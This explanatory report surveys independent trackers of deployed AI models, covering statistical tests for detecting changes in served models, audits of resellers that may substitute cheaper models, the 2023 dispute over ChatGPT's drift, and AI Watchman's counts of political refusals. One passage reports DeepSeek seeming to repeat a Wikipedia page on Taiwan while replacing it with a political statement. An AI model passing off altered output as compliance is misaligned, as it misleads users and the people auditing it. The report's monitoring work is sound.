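# Independent Public Trackers of Deployed AI Models: What They Measure and What They Can Claim

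## What independent trackers do and what kinds of claim they make

Universities, nonprofits, journalists and hobbyists keep public records of how AI models behave after release. Such a record is a tracker if the people who keep it work outside the company that built the model and repeat or update it, so that readers can compare results over time. A model's developer is the organisation that built or trained it. A deployer is whoever puts an AI system to use in a given setting, such as a bank that runs a chatbot on its website.

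The case for such records is that many people now rely on these models and little of the output is kept. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, cite a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans said they used AI to get the news at least occasionally. If someone asks ChatGPT whether they can vote in their state's primary election, the answer may differ from the one they would have got a month earlier. A researcher who did not ask at the time cannot find out what the earlier answer would have been.

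Trackers differ from one-off audits mainly because they repeat their measurements over time. Metaxa and Engler describe an AI audit as a study in which researchers send a system controlled inputs and analyse the outputs without inside knowledge, generally at a single point in time. The two can overlap, because auditors sometimes repeat a study at intervals, and a series of published, comparable audits is a tracker.

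A developer can test its own model more thoroughly than an outsider can, because its staff can inspect the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds), switch off parts of the product and test before release. They also choose which results to publish. Anthropic tests its Claude models for "political even-handedness" with open-source software. An outsider who ran that software every month and published the scores would be keeping a tracker, although Anthropic would have chosen the questions.

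Government inspectors can have the legal power to order a company to hand over records or answer questions, whereas people who run trackers can only ask. Governments can also monitor models from outside without using such powers, and Metaxa and Engler say that they, among others, should.

Trackers come in six main kinds:

- Change detectors send a model the same inputs at intervals and apply a statistical test to judge whether the model behind a name is still the same.
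- In repeated questioning, researchers put a fixed list of questions to one or more models every day or week and save the answers, as Metaxa and Engler do in their AI Watchman project.
- Collections of user reports gather conversations, screenshots and complaints from people who met some behaviour in ordinary use.
- Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, catalogue specific events in which someone alleges that an AI system contributed to harm or near harm.
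- Scorecards, such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index, rate companies against a fixed list of criteria, mostly using published documents.
- Release trackers log which models companies launch, alter or withdraw, and which documents come with them.

Trackers that detect changes in models or question them repeatedly produce their own evidence, so the people who run them decide what to ask and how often. Other kinds of tracker depend on what users, reporters and companies choose to make public.

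### The model and the product around it

Anyone who questions a chatbot is interacting with both a model and the software around it. The served model is the model that responds to a request from a user or program, whatever name the company sells it under. The surrounding software is everything between the user and that model, such as default settings, stored memory, filters and tools. It also delivers the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer or deployer gives the model before the user's message. The served model and the surrounding software together make up the served system.

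Programs reach a model through an API endpoint, an address for that particular model, while most people use an app or website that has its own system prompt and memory. OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra in ChatGPT Work, in its coding tool Codex and through its API, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A test of the API endpoint covers only one of these routes. Outsiders who test a commercial model usually have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights or internal workings.

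ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the surrounding software can affect a model's score. The test consists of small turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the model has to work out by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one test setup and 70.3% with another, as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

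ARC Prize, which runs the test, explains the two setups in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its report on an earlier model. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts long conversations so that earlier work remains usable. The scores below for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize, and the others come from Faisal.

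| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI had explained the mechanism in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard setup discarded the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

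OpenAI recommends testing with those settings, saying they match how people use its models in ChatGPT and Codex. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, and in September ARC Prize began publishing both scores. The standard setup is better for comparing models under equal conditions. The adapted setup is closer to what a paying user gets, though it still differs from ChatGPT, which has its own system prompt and stored memory.

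The choice can reverse a ranking. In ARC Prize's *Results* table, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, GPT-6.2 scores 100% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.72%. Faisal ranks Fable 5.2 first on the standard setup, at 81.2%, about 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Mixing setups also distorts comparisons over time. The same column lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, but the July figure comes from the standard setup and the September figure matches the adapted one. On the standard setup alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still a very large gain but 37 points smaller than the one in the column.

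Both the model and its harness (the software around it) contributed to the score, although the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* could suggest that only the harness did. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar help from software in OpenAI's July experiment and reached only 38.3%, on the public set of games. A tracker that reports the score under the model's name alone therefore omits the harness, which is part of what it measured.

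### Why language models are hard to watch

Metaxa and Engler write that a single measurement of a language model goes stale or misleads because these models are dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalised.

Metaxa and Engler use "dynamic" to mean that outputs vary even between announced updates. Part of the variation is chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Part comes from changes to the web, which affect the answers of models that search it. The rest comes from the company, which may adjust the model without an announcement or rewrite the system prompt. The term covers all of these causes, but a tracker has to separate them, because chance variation can occur without any change in the served system, while a rewritten system prompt is the kind of change a tracker is meant to detect.

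Many AI outputs are ephemeral. Google's AI-generated search answers disappear when the user closes the page, as do ChatGPT conversations held without logging in. Subscribers may have a longer history, but the company holds it. A tracker therefore has to start collecting outputs before anyone knows which questions will matter. The people running it have to guess at the topics, and nobody can fill the gaps later.

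Companies also embed models in larger software. Metaxa and Engler name Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails, two tools that look for harmful requests and alter or reject them, sometimes before they reach the model. Two services that advertise the same model can therefore behave differently because their filters differ. Hardware matters too, since a model that runs on a phone, such as Google's Gemini Nano, is likely to be smaller and less capable than one in a data centre. The ARC-AGI-3 scores measure the effect of setup unusually cleanly, because ARC Prize controlled both setups and published both results. Outsiders rarely know the setup behind a commercial chatbot.

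Personalisation is the newest of the four difficulties. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory feature in 2024, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Perplexity and xAI followed. The feature can store a user's name, job, location, preferences and earlier conversations, all of which can shape later answers. A tracker that uses a fresh account records the answers a new user would get. Long-standing users may get different answers, and repeating the questions from the fresh account won't reveal the difference.

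Metaxa and Engler conclude that researchers need continuous monitoring instead of occasional audits. Their argument is strong for the dynamic and ephemeral qualities, since only a series of saved answers can show change. Frequent testing helps much less with the other two. Hourly queries through one API endpoint, with no stored memory, reveal a great deal about that endpoint but almost nothing about the app. Tracking the app requires a wider choice of routes and accounts, which costs more.

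### Five kinds of claim

People who run trackers make claims of very different strength, often within the same paragraph. From easiest to hardest to support, these claims are that an output occurred, that one rate differs from another, that the served system changed, that a particular thing caused the change, and that the developer intended the change or broke a rule.

To show that a model produced a particular output, a tracker needs an authentic record of the exact input, any earlier conversation, the full reply, the date, the route of access and the settings. Suppose a chatbot tells a voter the wrong deadline for registration. A saved reply from the API endpoint proves that this happened. A cropped screenshot is weaker evidence because it can hide an earlier instruction to give a false answer. A single reply does not show how often the error happens, and failure to reproduce it does not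 refute the claim, because answers vary by chance.

To make a claim about rates, a tracker has to count all its tries as well as the errors. To compare two rates, it also has to use the same questions and grading for both, and run enough tries to rule out luck. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 requests in May and 15 of 100 in June. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance alone tends to move it, is √(0.10 × 0.90/100 + 0.15 × 0.85/100), or about 4.7 percentage points, so chance could easily produce the 5-point gap. With 1,000 requests in each month, the standard error falls to about 1.5 points, and the same gap would be hard to put down to chance. The formula assumes that the tries are independent and drawn from the questions of interest. A tracker that repeats one question about abortion a thousand times gets a good estimate for that question but a poor one for questions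 about abortion in general.

Even a clear difference in scores between May and June does not establish that the served system changed. The web pages the model consulted may have changed, the test account may have built up a memory, or the people running the tracker may have changed the program that grades answers. To check for a grading change, they can run a model with downloadable weights on their own computer and send it the same questions each month. That model stays fixed, so if its scores also change, the method is the cause.

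When those explanations fail, the tracker can claim that something between the request and the reply has changed, but usually not that the model itself has. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, ARC Prize measured GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort and 17.5% at low effort. If a company quietly lowered such a setting, its customers could easily believe they had been given a worse model.

The best evidence for a causal claim is an experiment in which only one thing changes. OpenAI had such evidence in July, when the same model played the same public games with the two settings off and then on. Outsiders can run similar experiments on any setting the API lets them control. They cannot switch off a company's internal filter to see whether refusals fall, so they rely on timing and comparison. They can check whether results on unrelated topics changed at the same time, whether other developers'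 models changed too, and whether the company published a note about an update. These checks can rule out some explanations but cannot settle the cause. When AI Watchman showed refusals rising on subjects then in the news, Metaxa and Engler wrote that the data "cannot prove a definitive causal link" and might indicate internal policy decisions.

To claim that a developer broke a rule, a tracker needs the text of the rule, a reason to think it applies, and facts that fall under it. These can be easier to establish than the cause of a model's behavior. For example, Google at first restricted what its Gemini model would answer about the 2024 elections in the United States and India. One saved reply to a question Google meant to block would have shown that the restriction failed in that instance, even without a measured rate or trend. Showing that a company broke a law against careless or deceptive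 conduct requires much more evidence, because it depends on what the company knew or told its customers.

Intention is even harder to establish, because the evidence for it is mostly internal, such as messages, design documents and testimony. Metaxa and Engler argue that the political outputs of language models are "neither accidental nor unconnected from the normative perspectives of their developers", citing the companies' published aims. OpenAI, for example, states that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. Such statements are good evidence of what a company wants in general, but they do not show that anyone there wanted a particular rise in refusals, which could just as well come from a filter that catches more than its designers intended.

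## Statistical tests for whether a served model has changed

Because a model's replies vary by chance, change detectors compare sets of outputs instead of single replies. They use a two-sample test, which assesses whether two sets of outputs, such as one collected in May and one in June, come from the same probability distribution.

The test starts from the null hypothesis that outputs collected at two different times come from the same distribution. It produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance, such as 0.05, the tracker reports a change. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a real change of a given size.

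If a model's weights are public, testers can create the reference set by running the original model themselves instead of relying on outputs from an earlier date. They can then compare it with outputs from a provider, a company that runs models on its own servers and charges for access. For closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, outsiders can only get reference outputs, whether current or past, from the developer's own service.

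### Comparing whole replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, framed the problem this way and proposed a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions:

MMD = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are two replies from the first set, and b and b′ are two from the second, all to the same prompt. E means the average. The function k, called a kernel, scores how similar two replies are. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a simple kernel that counts the positions at which two replies match.

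Suppose two May replies match at 80% of positions on average, as do two June replies, but a May reply matches a June reply at only 72%. The MMD is then 0.80 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.72 = 0.16. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

To measure the test's power, Gao and colleagues altered five open models in known ways, such as adding watermarks to the output or quantising the weights (storing them less precisely to save money). They used 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia and about 10 replies to each, with up to 50 tokens (words or fragments of words) per reply. The median power across the alterations was 77.4%.

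They then tested 31 endpoints from nine providers that sold access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Together AI's endpoints all passed, and the paper discloses that Liang has a conflict of interest as a co-founder of the company.

The test responds to anything that alters the text, so it is better at detecting a change in output than at checking which model is running. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tried it on endpoints the researchers had built themselves, so they knew which model each one used. The test wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest endpoints and missed 18.67% of substitutions. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) kept the model the same but varied the system prompt, the randomness setting and the documents supplied with the question.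 The test raised an alarm in 29 of 30 trials. These are all false alarms when the test is used to check the model's identity, though most correctly detect a change in the served system.

Small changes are harder to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that the test's power stayed below 20% when they quantised smaller models. They also measured large distances between copies of the same model and attributed them to differences in the software running the copies.

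Testers who have a model's weights can use more information than its text output. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a test that looks up each token from the API in the probabilities calculated by a local copy of the model. The test then checks whether the ranks are spread evenly, as they should be if the two models match. Outsiders cannot run this test on a closed model.

### Log probability tracking

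*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper test that doesn't require the model's weights. Before a model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the 5 to 20 highest probabilities (for a probability of 0.6, about −0.51). A one-token reply can therefore include up to 20 precise numbers in addition to its text.

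These numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly alter the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different chips. A tracker therefore cannot just check whether two readings are identical, and has to compare averages:

1. Send the prompt "x", ask for one token of output and save the log probabilities. Repeat this several times in each period.
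2. List every token that appears in any of the readings. If a token is missing from one reading, give it the lowest log probability in that reading, since its true value cannot be higher.
3. For each token, average the log probabilities in the earlier period and in the later one.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token. The mean of these differences is the statistic S.
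5. Pool all the readings, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes and calculate S again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of splits in which S is at least as large as the original S.

The last step is a permutation test, which compares the real split into "earlier" and "later" with random splits. If nothing has changed, the labels are arbitrary, and the real split should look much like the random ones.

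In an example with only one token, the earlier readings are −0.50, −0.52, −0.49 and −0.51, which average −0.505. The later ones are −0.60, −0.62, −0.59 and −0.61, which average −0.605, so S is 0.10. There are 70 ways to split eight readings into two groups of four, and only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped give a difference that large. The p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03.

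At the usual threshold of 0.05, that counts as a detected change. The token's probability has fallen from about 60% to about 55%, which doesn't show whether the model has become better or worse at anything.

The prompt "x" can reveal a change in, say, how a model writes code, because fine-tuning (further training) and quantisation usually alter all of a model's weights, which affects its response to almost any prompt. In the experiments, a 33-token prompt was only about one percentage point more accurate than "x".

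### The cost of testing all the time

A threshold that suits a single test produces many false alarms when a tracker tests constantly. A tracker that tests 189 endpoints every hour runs 4,536 tests a day. Even at a strict threshold of 0.001, it would raise about 4.5 false alarms a day by chance.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour, for a combined 42.8 years of observation. At a significance threshold of 0.001, they could have expected about 375 false alarms, enough to make the real changes hard to identify.

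*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the standard approach, in which a monitor updates a score as each result arrives and raises an alarm the first time the score exceeds a limit. The operator sets the limit to keep false alarms rare while nothing is changing. With a higher limit, the monitor raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect real changes and misses some of them.

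Chauvin and colleagues used a very strict rule in the field. They compared each window of 24 readings with the next, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. They would not have reported the change in the example above, which had an S of 0.10.

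They could not measure how often this rule was wrong because nobody outside the providers knew when the models had changed, so they call the changes "suspected".

### Accuracy and price

To test detection methods on models known to have changed, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding random noise. They compared three methods by AUC, which here is the probability that a method gives a higher score to an altered model than to an unaltered one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1. The yearly cost assumes hourly testing at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

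| Method | What it uses | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Replies of 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference in price is much clearer than the difference in accuracy. The 95% confidence intervals overlap a good deal, at 0.864 to 0.958 for log probability tracking and 0.802 to 0.944 for the algebra questions. Model Equality Testing probably did badly because many of the altered models were very close to the originals.

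In the laboratory, log probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but the detection rule used in the field would have missed many changes that small.

A tracker lasts only if its operators can afford to run it. DailyBench, which gave five models a set of benchmark questions four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

The main weakness of log probability tracking is that most APIs do not return log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned them. Access can also disappear. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there.

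### What the field study found

In more than four months of monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Thirty-four were in open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because the weights are published.

Most of the endpoints in the study served open models, which explains part of that imbalance but not all of it. The endpoints of OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had 3 suspected changes in 11.3 years of combined observation, or about one every four years per endpoint. None of the 3 was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The other seven providers had 34 suspected changes in 31.5 years, or about one a year per endpoint.

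In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some of the providers about the changes detected so far. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed or denied a particular change.

The study also covered only API endpoints. In three incidents in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt. A test of xAI's API would probably have missed these changes, since the modified prompt was part of the product on X.

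### B3IT, which needs only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, February 2026) presents B3IT, a method for APIs that return only text. At temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness, a model should always choose the most probable token. For a few prompts, however, the two most probable tokens are practically tied, and tiny fluctuations in the arithmetic make the model alternate between them. B3IT relies on these prompts, which are called border inputs.

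At low temperatures, a tie between two tokens is very sensitive to changes in the model. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so each appears half the time, and an update raises the first token's score by d. At temperature T, the first token's share becomes 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)). If d is 0.01 and the temperature is 1, the share rises from 50% to about 50.2%, which would take a very large number of replies to detect. If the temperature is 0.001, the share rises to more than 99.99%, and a handful of replies is enough to detect the change.

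To find border inputs, the researchers send an endpoint many very short prompts, three times each, and keep those that produce more than one answer. They then collect 50 reference replies to each of five such prompts. Each later check needs only three new replies per prompt.

On altered versions of nine open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly testing. The best text-only alternative, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

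Chauvin and colleagues also looked for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts and on 76% after 2,000. The share rose to 78% when they included endpoints where the model had to produce some paid reasoning first. They left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so these figures may not hold for the most expensive models. The method failed on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, and with it the first token.

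That search only showed where B3IT could work. In earlier monitoring, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. Eight showed a lasting change.

Together AI's public changelog explains one of the eight changes. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. Although the company announced the change, Chauvin pointed out in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that any program using the old name would have started getting answers from a different model. Two of the other changes may reflect a similar switch between versions of DeepSeek. The remaining five are unexplained.

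### Endpoint fingerprints

Chauvin wrote that a website with live results was in progress. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes one that already exists, Stability Arena, which shows when endpoints changed and how much providers of the same model differ.

The program behind it, Stability Monitor, fingerprints each endpoint, typically every few hours. A fingerprint is the set of replies to 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts. The program turns each reply into a vector, a list of numbers, and compares two fingerprints by their energy distance. This is twice the average distance between replies from different fingerprints, minus the average distance between replies within each fingerprint. It has the same structure as the MMD, with distances in place of similarities.

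Stability Monitor handles repeated testing by accumulating evidence as e-values, which average at most 1 as long as nothing has changed. Several weak signals can together trigger an alarm, and the operator can check as often as they like without raising the false alarm rate.

In controlled trials, the program detected a new model family, a new version, different inference software and quantisation at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

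Results varied widely among real providers. In November 2025, almost every new fingerprint of the Kimi-K2 model at DeepInfra triggered a change event, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. In December the program flagged a change at another provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to a different hardware supplier after a machine failed.

When the model behind an AI agent changes, its actions may shift before its wording does. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the MMD to the tools an agent chooses. The kernel equals 1 if two replies to the same task pick the same option and 0 otherwise.

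### Resellers that may serve a different model

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes between detecting a change within what a provider regards as one model and detecting that the provider has swapped one model for another. Swaps are the main worry with resellers (also called relays or shadow APIs), which sell access to other companies' models, often at a discount or in countries where the developers do not offer them. A reseller could charge for an expensive model and send the requests to a cheap one.

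Zhang and colleagues identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of them with LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a library of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched the wrong model. For instance, GPT-5 from two of the resellers most closely matched GLM-4, a small open model.

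Some of the 11 may be false alarms. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints in a trial by Zhang and colleagues, but 5 of 16 (31%) in one by Fang and colleagues. *Real Money, Fake Models* rightly cautions that a match "supports but does not prove backend identity", and that a mismatch does not establish what the operator intended.

Fang and colleagues designed a test to ignore harmless differences in settings. They use obscure factual questions that the genuine model answers the same way every time, including some it always gets wrong, and count how often the reseller's answers differ. In trials on 16 models, the method detected all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense, with no false alarms.

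The researchers applied the test to 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms. It flagged 7, including 6 listed as Claude models. Two of the 7 were close to the threshold. The researchers say finding the causes would take further evidence.

Audits of this kind have become very cheap. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that costs between $0.003 and $0.048. It asks five simple multiple-choice questions, such as picking a letter or a colour, 50 times each and compares the answer frequencies with those from the official API. However, changes in settings alone can make an honest endpoint fail the audit.

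*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026), the largest recent audit of resellers, tested 20 that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Seven of the 10 that charged less than the official price gave significantly different answers for at least one model, compared with 2 of the 10 that charged the same or more. With only 10 resellers in each group, even this gap has a p-value of 0.07, and the sample was not random.

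Wu and colleagues repeated the test on 35 reseller-model pairs 11 to 18 days later, and seven pairs gained or lost a flag. The resellers may have changed something, or the difference may be chance. Retesting the official APIs would have shown how often flags change by chance, but the researchers did not do this.

A reseller that passes a test may still be substituting another model some of the time. Wu and colleagues simulated a reseller that answered a quarter of GPT-6 Astra requests with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, and their test flagged it only 4% of the time. The detection rate rose to 77.7% when half the requests went to Luna. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a method for estimating the share of diverted requests, which works if the substitute is in the method's library of known models.

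Partial changes can also happen by accident. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### Cause, importance and quality

A well-designed test can show that a served system's outputs have changed, but not why, whether the change matters, or whether quality fell.

Extra evidence about why answers differ is often ambiguous too. Wu and colleagues found that five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. The resellers may have been adding long hidden instructions, which could also explain different answers, or they may have been counting tokens differently.

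Chauvin and colleagues detected 37 changes, a total that counts a superficial change the same as a completely new model. One of the 37 was on a small model hosted by Chutes, where the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. This was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

Distance is also a poor guide to differences in quality. Gao and colleagues compared the MMD between pairs of endpoints with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. The MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap (R² = 0.392). It has no direction, so an improvement can increase it as much as a decline can.

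A fingerprint alone can also miss a large drop in quality. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model in LLMmap's library at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 83.82% through Google's own API.

Chauvin and colleagues suggest tracking log probabilities as a cheap way to decide when to run more expensive tests. To find out whether quality fell, a tracker then has to grade answers to a fixed set of questions or examine records of real work, as users of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code have done.

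## Asking the same questions week after week

Asking a model the same questions repeatedly costs far more than tracking its log probabilities, but grading the answers can show whether the model now makes more mistakes or refuses more requests. The results depend heavily on which questions researchers choose and how they grade the answers.

### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, so it was clear that the models differed, but people disagreed about what the differences meant.

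In the best-known test, the researchers asked the models whether numbers such as 17,077 are prime (divisible only by 1 and themselves) and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's decline got most of the attention, with headlines such as DW's *Is ChatGPT getting dumber?* (2023).

Those figures come from a revised version of the paper. In the first version, all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". On a test of only primes, a switch from one guess to the other looks like a collapse in ability.

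Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell by 33 points, probably because of which composites they chose. Narayanan and Kapoor had used products of two primes and left out any number with a factor below 30, so that no shortcut would work. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where more than half of all composite numbers are even. The March version could easily tell that those weren't prime. The June version called about 99% of all the numbers composite, so it was right about half the time.

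The revised paper also shows that most of the fall came from the instruction to think step by step, which the June version of GPT-4 mostly ignored. With the instruction, its average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. Without it, GPT-4 scored 59.6% in March and 51.0% in June, a gap of 9 points instead of 33.

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly objected that the study measured behaviour, which many readers took for ability. A model gets its abilities mostly from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training. Fine-tuning is cheaper, and companies repeat it often. It affects whether the model shows an ability in response to a particular prompt. They concluded that the study contained no evidence of lost ability. To show such a loss, a tracker would have to try several phrasings of a task and find that the newer model failed on all of them.

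The study also reported that GPT-4 had become worse at producing usable code. The researchers took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and submitted each reply unedited to the site's automatic checker, which accepted 52% of the March replies and 10% of the June ones. But the June version had started to put triple quotation marks around its code, probably so that it would display neatly in a chat window, and the checker treated them as errors. When Chen and colleagues removed everything except the code, the June version scored 70%, while the March version still scored 52%. With only 50 problems, that 18-point gain is slightly less than two standard errors.

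Both ways of grading measure something that matters to users. Someone reading the June replies could ignore the extra marks, but a program that ran each reply directly would have stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point, and add that frustrated users will find little comfort in hearing that the model still has the ability and they only need to rewrite their prompts.

On questions that required the model to search Wikipedia through a standard piece of software, GPT-4's score instead rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, at least partly because the software could not parse the format of the March version's replies. James Zou, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American that it was "very difficult to say" whether the models were getting better or worse in general (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

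In the study, GPT-3.5 changed its answer to 27% of opinion-poll questions between March and June. To find out how much of that was chance, the researchers also ran each version twice, a check that deserves to be copied more often than it has been. The March version's answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of questions and the June version's on 7.0%, so chance explains only a small part of the change.

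Comparing a model's answers on two dates cannot show when a change happened or whether it lasted. *ChatLog* (2023) describes an early attempt to address this with a growing dataset of ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, collected both monthly and daily. Chen and colleagues note that most of the shifts it recorded were less than 5%.

### How AI Watchman counts refusals

AI Watchman applies repeated questioning to political and social topics, and tracks refusals instead of accuracy. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, describe the procedure:

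1. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. They sorted these 421 topics into 52 categories.
2. They matched each topic to about ten Wikipedia pages. Some pages served several topics, so the final set has 3,121 texts. They fixed the version of each page and had a machine translate it into Chinese.
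3. They send each text to a model after the words "repeat after me:".
4. A program checks each reply for signs of a refusal.
5. A public website shows the share of refused texts in each category over time.

In 2025 they ran the test every two weeks on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot, which they tested in both English and Chinese. They also sent the texts to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags content such as violence and self-harm. Metaxa and Engler now describe the queries as weekly.

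The repetition task makes grading easier because the right answer is known in advance and nobody has to judge whether a political statement is fair. Because Wikipedia's tone is neutral, a refusal is also more likely to be a reaction to the subject. But few people ask a chatbot to repeat an encyclopedia article, and a model that refuses to repeat a page on abortion may still answer questions about abortion. GPT-5 often offered a summary of the page it had refused to repeat.

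Some refusals are error codes, which are easy to count. For the rest, Dai and colleagues read each model's replies from the first round and listed the phrases it used to refuse, such as "I can't repeat" and "beyond my current scope". They count any later reply that contains a listed phrase as a refusal. The lists matched every refusal in the first round, but a model can start refusing in new words. The move from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 required an almost entirely new list.

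The program also misses refusals that look like compliance. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused to repeat Wikipedia's page on Taiwan. In April it appeared to comply, but replaced the text with a statement that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". Checking for a list of phrases would count this change as an improvement. Dai and colleagues built classifiers to find such replies, but decided they required too much manual checking to use in the regular system.

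| Model or filter | Texts refused | Refused on Chinese sensitive topics | Texts refused in some rounds but not others |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 173 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 62 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% | 92 |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% | 7 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | 3 |

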